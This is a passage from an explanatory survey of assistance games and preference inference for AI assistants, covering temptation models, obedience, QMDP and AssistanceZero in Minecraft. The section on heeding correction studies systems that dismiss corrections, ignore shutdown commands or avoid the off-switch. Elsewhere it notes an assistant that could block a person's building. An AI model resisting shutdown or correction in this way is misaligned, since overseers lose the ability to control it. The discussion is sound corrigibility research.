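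Systematic departures from the assistant's model of a person are more dangerous than random slips because they do not average out. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like someone who wants to smoke, however many days the assistant observes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built models of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and used them to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together.

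They model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at a delay of $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets the strength of the discount. If $k$ is 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same payments are worth 100/31, or 3.23, and 110/32, or 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

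Evans and colleagues considered someone choosing where to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that included temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. A probability of 0.59 is weak support for the café, and it depends on the modeller's prior probability of random errors.

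Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The richer model therefore resembles how people explain one another's behaviour, which is some reason to prefer it to the Boltzmann model. The ratings can't show that either explanation is true, since Alice and Beth are fictional.

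A false belief can look like a preference too. Beth's long route also passes near a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. If an assistant assumes that she knows everything it knows, it can't consider the second explanation.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, found the same problem in comparisons of short clips of behaviour, which are often used to learn rewards. Imagine a robot on the second square of a row of eight, with a treasure worth 10 on the last square and a penalty of 1 for each step. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left, to the edge. Clip B shows it moving two steps right. Neither clip reaches the treasure, so a person comparing them has to imagine what happens next. Someone who believes that leaving the row on the left brings the robot back on the right will think clip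 A ends one step from the treasure.

| Person's belief about the left edge | Clip A: cost so far + expected future | Clip B: cost so far + expected future |
|---|---|---|
| It wraps round to the right | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| It is a dead end | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

If the assistant scores only the rewards within each clip, it expects everyone to choose A, which has a penalty of 1 instead of 2. When somebody chooses B, it has to wrongly infer a reward for the squares on the right. Another method assumes that people judge each move by its true long-term value. If an assistant using this method knows that the edge is a dead end and sees someone choose A, it will infer that they want something on the left.

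Marklund and Van Roy instead model people as choosing by the totals in the table. Each total, which they call the *bootstrapped return*, is the reward within the clip plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward to come. The assistant learns the reward function and the estimate as separate quantities. They prove that if such a pair fits the person's preferences between clips, its reward function ranks complete futures as the person does. The method works even if people do judge clips only by the rewards inside them.

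The proof assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. It also assumes that the person imagines every clip continuing according to one consistent picture of the world, in which the effects of any clip eventually fade. This last condition fails if the person believes that losing a chess piece in one clip would ruin everything forever. The assistant also has more to learn under this model, because it needs an estimate of the future for every state in which a clip might end.

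### Skill, and advice that people don't follow

An assistant that misjudges a person's skill can also misread what they want. In experiments by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, fixing the skill level at a wrong value raised regret about a hundredfold compared with inferring it. But *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that assuming the wrong noise level need not matter. The robot in that paper picks the weights that make a person's orders most probable. If it assumes twice the true noise, it infers weights twice as large, but their proportions stay the same, so the robot takes the same actions.

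The two results probably differ because only one of the robots could change the overall scale of its weights. In Milli and colleagues' proof, which covers a game where each decision is independent of the next, the robot can change the size of its weights to compensate for the error. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fixed the total size of the weights, so their robot had to attribute unexpected mistakes to different priorities. Milli and colleagues also found that an ideal Bayesian robot, which averages over a prior, loses this protection.

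Inferring skill and preferences together does not always separate them. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues applied their discrete method to six people, each of whom had drawn roads and restricted areas on a warehouse map and then steered a simulated robot through it once. For one person, the belief was split between a skilled driver who did not care about the roads and an unskilled one who did not care about the restricted areas. For another, the method inferred no interest in the roads, and the optimal route under those weights broke the road directions 37 times, compared with 23 for the person's own driving. That person had drawn the roads themselves, so clumsy steering seems at least as likely as indifference to explain their 23 violations. The true weights were unknown, so the study could not determine which explanation was correct.

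An assistant with a wrong model of the user can do harm even when it knows the goal perfectly. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, consider an assistant that can only make suggestions, each of which the user accepts with probability α. The user first chooses between left, which gives a reward of 0.5, and right, which leads to a second choice. There, going right again gives 1 and going left gives −1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first choice and gets 0.5. At the second choice, they would pick at random and get 0 on average.

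The best plan for the task is to go right twice, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests that. The user stays on the safe route with probability 1 − α. Otherwise they reach the second choice, where they follow the advice with probability α and guess if they don't. Their expected reward is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

For α = 0.8 this is 0.74, a clear improvement over no help, but for α = 0.25 it is 0.44, which is worse than no help. The assistant does harm for any α between 0 and one half, because it has led the user somewhere that is good only for people who keep following its suggestions. A better assistant would suggest the safe route unless α is above one half.

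Dieckow and Murena's remedy is for the assistant to plan for the user's likely reactions as well as the task. They prove that this never leaves the user worse off than acting alone if the assistant knows how the user behaves. When it doesn't know, their assistant estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user does after rejecting one. In a small grid world with simulated users, it clearly beat task-optimal advice when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, and did as well as an assistant that knew their behaviour. The worst losses came from greatly overestimating how often users would accept suggestions. The study included no real users, whose willingness to accept advice might change for reasons its model omits.

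### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues use the Boltzmann parameter β to detect when the robot's model of the person may be wrong. Their robot infers β together with the reward weights instead of fixing it in advance. If some set of weights explains the person's movements well, the belief settles on those weights and a high β. If none does, the movements look like noise, and β falls for every set of weights. The value of β is informative only if the weights have a fixed overall size, since doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling β.

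One test used a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot knew three features: the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. When a person demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights, with a moderately high β. When a simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from a person's body, which was not one of the features, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

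Physical corrections call for a faster estimate. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have had the same effect on the features it knows, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. If a push of strength 2 would have been enough, a push of 2.1 gives an estimate of β about 50 times as high as a push of 5 does. The excess effort suggests that the person wanted something else. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's model included only the distance to the table. A robot with a fixed β changed its weight on that distance and began to oscillate, while a robot that estimated β left it mostly unchanged.

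Estimating β would not always reveal that the omelette is missing from the assistant's list of goals. Suppose the shop has two sections, so that someone choosing at random takes an item from the refrigerated one half the time. Random choice then explains ten refrigerated items better than cake does, by $(0.5/0.3)^{10}$, or about 165 to 1, and the estimate of β falls. If the shop has five equal sections, random choice gives each refrigerated item a probability of only 0.2. Cake then explains the ten items better than random choice does, by about 58 to 1, and the assistant has no reason to suspect a missing goal. Estimating β reveals a missing goal when the listed goals predict the person's choices worse than chance, but a wrong goal can predict them better than chance and still be far from what the person wants.

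Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, because a richer space can explain almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect that no one hypothesis explains them all. Adding hypotheses makes it less likely that the true goal is missing, but harder to notice when it is. Richer human models create a similar problem. If a model can attribute actions to temptation, ignorance or clumsiness, a few actions fit many preferences, and the assistant can choose between them only by making assumptions about how people plan, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

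A robot that detects that its model of the person is missing a feature still has to learn that feature. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that designers may be unable to list everything people care about. For example, how close to a laptop a robot can carry coffee depends on the person and the situation. The thesis extends confidence estimates to remote control of a robot and proposes that people teach the robot missing features directly.

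### When the assistant stops heeding correction

An assistant that detects a poor fit still has to decide how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot on a shared task should stop and ask for clarification, while a robot that works close to a person and receives occasional corrections may dismiss the ones it cannot explain and carry on. Dismissing a correction is sensible when it keeps the robot from learning a false preference from an accidental bump, but it is the wrong response if the person was trying to protect a laptop that the robot's features do not represent.

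An overconfident assistant can dismiss a correction without any such rule. Suppose the assistant holds up the cocoa, and the customer who wants an omelette says no. If the assistant assumes that people answer wrongly 10% of the time, a no is nine times as likely from someone baking bread as from someone making a chocolate cake. The odds of cake fall from 58 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1. The assistant still believes cake is 86% likely, so it treats the refusal as a mistake. After a second no, it decides that bread is more likely and fetches yeast.

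Disobedience is sometimes useful. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that if the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does better on average than one that always obeys.

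The guarantee no longer holds when the robot's features are incomplete. Suppose a car has three speeds, and its two features are progress and engine noise. Each feature rises by the same amount from slow to middle as from middle to fast. A weighted sum of these features can never make the middle speed better than both of the others, so a passenger who asks for the middle speed will never get it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten true features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

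A robot can test whether its model of the person is missing features. If the model has the right features, there are nearly always weights that make any single order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether weights fitted to each order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulation, a robot with this test earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and did no worse after the first ten orders when none were missing.

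*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a different error can make a shutdown command fail. In the paper's game, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system starts the risky action but before any harm occurs.

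The faulty system considers two possibilities for what the person wants, and carrying on is the better choice under both. No order can therefore change its decision, so its uncertainty doesn't make it defer as intended. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. Since no game can yield a reward above 2, the expected reward is negative whatever the person does.

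A hard-coded shutdown fixes this version of the problem. The person orders the safe action, and then a shutdown if the system disobeys, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The fix fails if the faulty system can reach the risky outcome by a path on which nobody can shut it down. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes the correct system switch itself off too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button raises its reward even trivially.

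The proof that an uncertain robot does best by deferring to a rational person assumes a correct model, so these results do not contradict it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out the conditions for deference. The system must have well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and treat the person's interventions as sufficiently rational evidence about it. The system must also have no other source of the same information, or it may prefer to disable the off-switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

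Milli and colleagues reply that designers should aim for intelligent disobedience in the long run, but for now should prefer models with too many features, so that errors lead to more obedience. This helps with missing features but would not correct Carey's sign error. Carey argues more generally that a system built to handle some kinds of misspecification will resist correction when it has another kind. He wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified module instead of on a correct prior and reward function. That seems right for a stop command, since obeying one by mistake usually does little harm, but his examples show that the module must also keep the system from avoiding the button.

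Another reply is to train the system to defer, rather than rely on it to reason its way to deference. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training may make *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction, stable. The system could then keep accepting correction even if it were wrong about the person's goal. But the disposition would have to carry over to situations unlike those in training, where the system's model is also most likely to leave out the person's goal.

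## How can an assistant plan when there are too many possible goals to list?

An assistant with a perfect model of the person still has to turn its belief about their goal into a decision. If the goal is one of three recipes, the assistant can work out the best plan for each recipe and for each answer to a question. But it can't even write down its belief about $10^{400}$ possible houses as a list of probabilities, because the list would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

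Planning ahead is harder still, because the best action at a later step depends on what the assistant has seen by then. Suppose the person and the assistant each have 100 sensible actions at every step. There are 10,000 possible histories after one step and $10^{40}$ after ten, and each can lead to a different belief. The Minecraft games that Laidlaw and colleagues study last up to 1,500 steps. Fern and colleagues' PSPACE-completeness result suggests that no method avoids this growth in every game. Malik and colleagues' algorithm is exponentially faster than solving the POMDP directly, but Lazarski and Fisac still consider it too slow for an assistant that has to respond while someone waits.

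### Averaging over the goals

A common shortcut, *QMDP*, scores each action by its average value over the goals:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the assistant's belief in θ, and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ now and then acting perfectly for someone with parameters θ. Each $Q(s,a;\theta)$ comes from an ordinary decision problem with a known goal, so the assistant never has to plan over beliefs. Fern et al. and Javdani et al. built assistants that used versions of this method.

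But the assistant can't act perfectly for θ without knowing θ. QMDP in effect assumes that the assistant will learn the goal by the next step, whatever it does now. For example, the customer from the first section is making chocolate cake with probability 0.8. Suppose asking a question lowers the reward by 0.05, waiting for a step lowers it by 0.01, and the customer does nothing in the meantime.

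| Plan | Value according to QMDP | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an item for chocolate cake | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then fetch | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wait, then fetch | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59 |

QMDP gets the value of the question right, but only because it assumes the answer will arrive whether or not the assistant asks. It therefore selects waiting, which carries a smaller penalty. Waiting doesn't change the belief, so QMDP makes the same choice at every later step. It never values a question more than any other delay with the same penalty, and the same is true of exploring, such as looking in a cupboard to see what the customer usually bakes.

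The shortcut works much better when evidence arrives without the assistant having to seek it, as when a person steering a robot arm with joysticks constantly supplies it. Lazarski and Fisac, who extend QMDP to two players, call the method's assumption optimistic and rarely accurate. The assumption is exactly right in their block-building task if the person teaches, because the first informative block then reveals the goal.

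QMDP also requires a value for every goal, so it cannot be used with $10^{400}$ possible houses unless the reward has structure that simplifies the sum over goals.

### The Minecraft game

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Each player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. Only the person sees the goal house, and the players cannot send each other messages, so the assistant has to learn about the house by watching the person build.

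Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 20,000 actions. Of these, 11,000 place a block (one of ten types in one of 1,100 locations), 1,100 break a block, and 7 move the player or do nothing. The rest appear to be the 11,000 ways of handing a block to the other player, which have no use in the version they study because blocks are unlimited. Players can reach only nearby locations, so usually only a small fraction of the actions are possible at any moment.

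The paper does not explain the figure of $10^{400}$ goals. Each house must leave a gap of one block on every side, so it fits into 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. Ten block types would allow $10^{576}$ arrangements, and five would allow about $10^{403}$, so the published figure is probably a cautious estimate. Nearly all of these arrangements are heaps of random blocks. The actual goals come from a dataset of houses that people built when asked to build any house they liked, some scaled down to fit. The figure therefore describes how many goals the assistant could represent, which is far more than it met in training.

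The reward is the reduction in *edit distance* $d$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure into the goal:

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

where $s'$ is the state after both players have acted. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise correct actions.) If an action reduces the distance from 200 to 199, both players earn 1.

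This reward is a sum over locations, so the assistant can average it over all possible goals using only the probability of each block type at each location. That takes 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for every complete house. If a location has a 70% chance of being stone in the goal and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

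### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows what each move leads to and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither, because the person's next action and the reward both depend on θ. AssistanceZero learns to predict them. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or *heads*:

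- The **policy head** gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The **value head** estimates the total reward still to come.
- The **reward-parameter head** gives the probability of each block type at each location of the goal.
- The **human-action head** gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The program uses these predictions in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation has five steps:

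1. Starting from the current history $h$, select a promising assistant action.
2. Sample a human action from the human-action head, work out the resulting state, and add both actions to the history.
3. Estimate the reward for this step from the predicted block types.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the tree, and run the network on that history.
5. Pass the rewards collected on the way, plus the network's estimate of the reward still to come, back up the tree to update the average value of each action taken.

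In the first step, the program selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R)+c\,\pi(a^R\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}$$

where $Q$ is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is its probability from the policy head, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has tried 16 actions from this history. Action A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 9 tries, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.8. Action B has an average value of only 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, but the search has tried it just twice, so it scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.9 and goes next. The program runs 100 simulations for each decision in training, then favours the actions it tried most.

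The second step distinguishes this search from QMDP. The simulated human action becomes part of the history, so the predictions about the house change further down the tree, much as they would in a real game. The search can therefore give a higher score to an assistant action that would make the person's next moves more informative.

In the third step, the program estimates the person's reward with the predictions it makes after the person acts, because that action is evidence about the goal. The assistant chooses its own action without seeing θ, so that action adds no evidence. The program scores it with the earlier predictions, which gives the same answer on average with less noise.

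### Training the network

During training, the assistant plays with a simulated person on houses drawn from the dataset. Because the training program draws each house, it can compare the network's predictions with the truth. It adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five terms, averaged over the steps of each game. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

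| Term | What it teaches the network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | To choose the actions that the search chose | 1 |
| $(\hat V(h)-\text{reward that followed})^2$ | To predict the reward still to come | 0.01 |
| $-\log\hat p(\theta\mid h)$ | To predict the goal house | 3 |
| $D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p(\theta\mid h)\,\Vert\,\hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta))$ | To stay close to what it predicted when it played the game | Rises from 0 to 30 |
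| $-\log\hat p(a^H\mid h)$ | To predict the person's next action | 1 |

The network learns to approximate Bayes' rule, though no part of this method applies the rule explicitly. If a location turned out to be stone in 70% of the training games with a given history, the third term is smallest when the network predicts 70%, which is what Bayes' rule would give for the same prior and human model. The network approximates this calculation for histories it has never seen, so it doesn't need a list of goals.

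Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the network's predictions drifted towards whichever houses it had seen most recently. Without that term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. Without the network's memory of earlier steps, that share fell to about zero.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards, without planning. Each assistant played 1,000 games with the same simulated person, using houses that were not in the training set.

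| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … also trained to place the right block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

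PPO can build a house well when it knows the goal. As an assistant, it has to use the same noisy reward to learn both what the house looks like and how to help. The reward is noisy because it depends partly on what the person does, and because even a sensible guess about a block sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing or breaking a block is usually a mistake, so PPO learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions gave a slightly better assistant, but that assistant no longer shares the person's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

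The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the published settings imply about 8.2 million steps of play for AssistanceZero and 4.9 million for PPO. Still, more training seems unlikely to close the performance gap, since none of the 21 PPO variants in a wider set of tests built more than 7.2% of the goal, and one did considerably more damage than building.

AssistanceZero did just as well when the policy head chose actions without any search, so the search is useful mainly for training the policy head. It is less clear how much the assistant gained from anticipating what it would learn, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant that combined the same goal predictions with QMDP. The gain may be small in this game, where the assistant can see what the person builds whether or not it seeks information.

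### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant can only learn to interpret the kind of behaviour it meets in training, so the choice of human model matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO, in a form close to the Boltzmann model. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to imitate recorded play. The recordings covered 18 games by five people, who played half the games alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three used *piKL*, which runs a tree search for high-reward actions but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so it plans ahead while still playing roughly as people do.

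In the table, *cross entropy* measures how badly a model predicts real players' actions. The first figure is for people building alone and the second for people with an assistant.

| Human model | Cross entropy | Goal completed alone after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 / 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 / 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, solo games | 2.11 / 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
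| Cloning, assisted games | 2.13 / 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all games | 1.89 / 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 / 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 / 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 / 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 14%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. The reward-maximising models build far faster than people and in a different way. The cloned models predict individual actions best, but their small errors accumulate, and they finish much less of the house.

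Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. The researchers chose the piKL model based on all 18 games. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as the cloned models did and built at close to human speed.

Their results also count against the common assumption that a person's actions depend only on the current state and the goal. Cloned models that used earlier steps predicted people better than those that didn't, possibly because a player's earlier moves show how skilled they are. The piKL model also makes a simplifying assumption, that the other player will do nothing. It can imitate a person who adapts to a helper, but it doesn't plan how to teach the helper.

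### Comparison with imitation, and with real people

Most of today's language-model assistants first learn to predict human-written text and then learn from examples of good assistance. Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft versions of both stages. They pretrained an assistant on 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, and it acted only when it was confident. They then trained this assistant on recordings of an expert human helper, using *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). With the piKL human model, the pretrained assistant built 2.3% of the goal and the SFT assistant 2.9%, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The number of human actions fell from 245 to 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the SFT assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

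The SFT assistant learned from only nine recorded games of expert help, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. The result shows that a simulator can make up for a shortage of recorded assistance, but not how SFT would perform with thousands of recordings. They did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback in the comparison, partly because raters would struggle to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

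Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, neither the assistants nor the human expert had seen the houses before.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the SFT assistant at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of about half a point or less either way. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test), and were impressed by how well it learned from corrections. Sixteen participants are enough to show that the assistant is useful outside simulation, but not to measure precisely how much less helpful it is than the human expert.

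### Structure in the prior, not in the utility

AssistanceZero can handle a huge number of goals partly because the reward is a sum over blocks, so the network can predict each location separately. These separate predictions can't represent which blocks go together. If a roof is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network predicts 50% stone and 50% wood at every roof location, just as it would for a roof of randomly mixed blocks. This does little harm in the game because, once the person places one stone block, the network can shift its predictions towards stone across the whole roof. It has learned from other houses that roofs tend to be made of one material.

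Predicting each block separately would fail for a person who cares only about complete, matching roofs. Suppose a roof of 20 blocks is worth 1 if every block is of the type the person wants, and 0 otherwise. If there is a 50% chance that the person wants stone, an all-stone roof has an expected value of 0.5. Multiplying the 20 separate predictions gives less than one in a million, so the assistant would have almost no reason to build the roof. When blocks are valuable only together, the assistant would need a belief about whole roofs.

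The method also needs a collection of complete goals to train on. Minecraft has one because people had already built the houses, but collecting thousands of complete descriptions of what people want from a holiday or a kitchen would be harder. The tests used new houses from the same dataset, so they show that the assistant can generalise to other houses, but not that it can generalise to a bridge. The network never gives any block type a probability of exactly zero, so the assistant could still infer a bridge, but a person might have to build much of it before the assistant stopped predicting walls.

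### Guarantees for small preference spaces

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ from a finite set of size $N$ and chooses an action. The assistant sees that action and responds, and then both see a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Nothing else carries over between rounds, so the assistant doesn't have to plan ahead. The hard part is agreeing on what each of the person's actions should mean.

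The number of possible pairs of policies is enormous even here. With 20 preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ policies for the person and $10^{10}$ for the assistant, which makes $10^{30}$ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the players earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair could have earned in the same rounds:

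$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(\pi_H,\pi_A)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

The algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds without the shared code and four times as many with it.

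The 63% factor comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is in effect a menu that pairs each human action with one response, and the person picks whichever pair suits their current preference. A new pair adds less to a menu that already contains good ones. Efficient algorithms can approximately solve problems of this kind, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that none can guarantee a larger fraction in their game unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are not equal.

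The guarantee is hard to apply to an assistant like the one in Minecraft. The running time grows with $N$, which makes $10^{400}$ preferences infeasible. The regret bound doesn't depend on $N$, but it grows with the number of actions. With ten actions for each player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the $T^{3/4}$ bound gives no useful limit on regret until about 100 million rounds, although learning could be much faster in practice. The person also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm and change strategy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant also needs to see the reward after each round, so in ordinary use the person would have to report how satisfied they are every time.

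### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant might also avoid listing goals by never inferring one. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) study two players who want to minimise the same cost, which only one of them knows. The other, the helper, sees the first player's actions but never the cost or how it changes. They give a learning rule for the helper and prove that repeated play converges to the best policies. They tested it in experiments with people and on a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a reinforcement-learning agent as the other player.

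The helper doesn't use a hypothesis space, so there is no risk that its designer left the true goal out of it. The proof instead relies on two conditions on the shape of the cost. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the slope to be close to zero only where the cost is close to its minimum, and the second condition limits how quickly the slope can change. A smooth bowl satisfies both, but a shallow valley beside a deeper one fails the first, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of the shallow valley and the helper could settle there. These conditions suit continuous adjustments, such as how hard to push, better than discrete choices between blocks.

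A helper that doesn't infer the person's goal has no basis for generalising. AssistanceZero can finish an unfamiliar roof once the person has started it, because it has learned what roofs usually look like. Adaptive play has to reach a good policy through repeated interaction, which is reasonable for a control that someone adjusts many times a minute but not for a house they build once.

### Assistance games for language models

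Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written task description. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated person, because the judge would still check its work against the task description. For a coding assistant, some of the tests that make up θ could be hidden even from the simulated person.

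Researchers have since trained assistants in conversations with simulated users. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats a conversation as a POMDP in which the user's goal is hidden and the only reward comes at the end. Users with the same goal can phrase their requests very differently, so it takes many conversations to estimate how well one is going, and PPO had similar trouble with noisy rewards in Minecraft. To address this problem, the paper breaks the final reward into estimates for each turn.

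The human model is a weak point here too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to play a user, writes simple and direct messages that make the assistant's job too easy, because its developers trained it to be a good assistant. A model trained to imitate users behaved more like real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most training still relies on role-playing models, and studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varies how much of the simulated user's reply reaches the assistant during training.

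In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply assistance games to language models without any training. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals stated in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, asks a language model to propose a few possible intents and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under these intents, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks the question only if that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. Unlike QMDP, it accounts for the value of what the answer would reveal.

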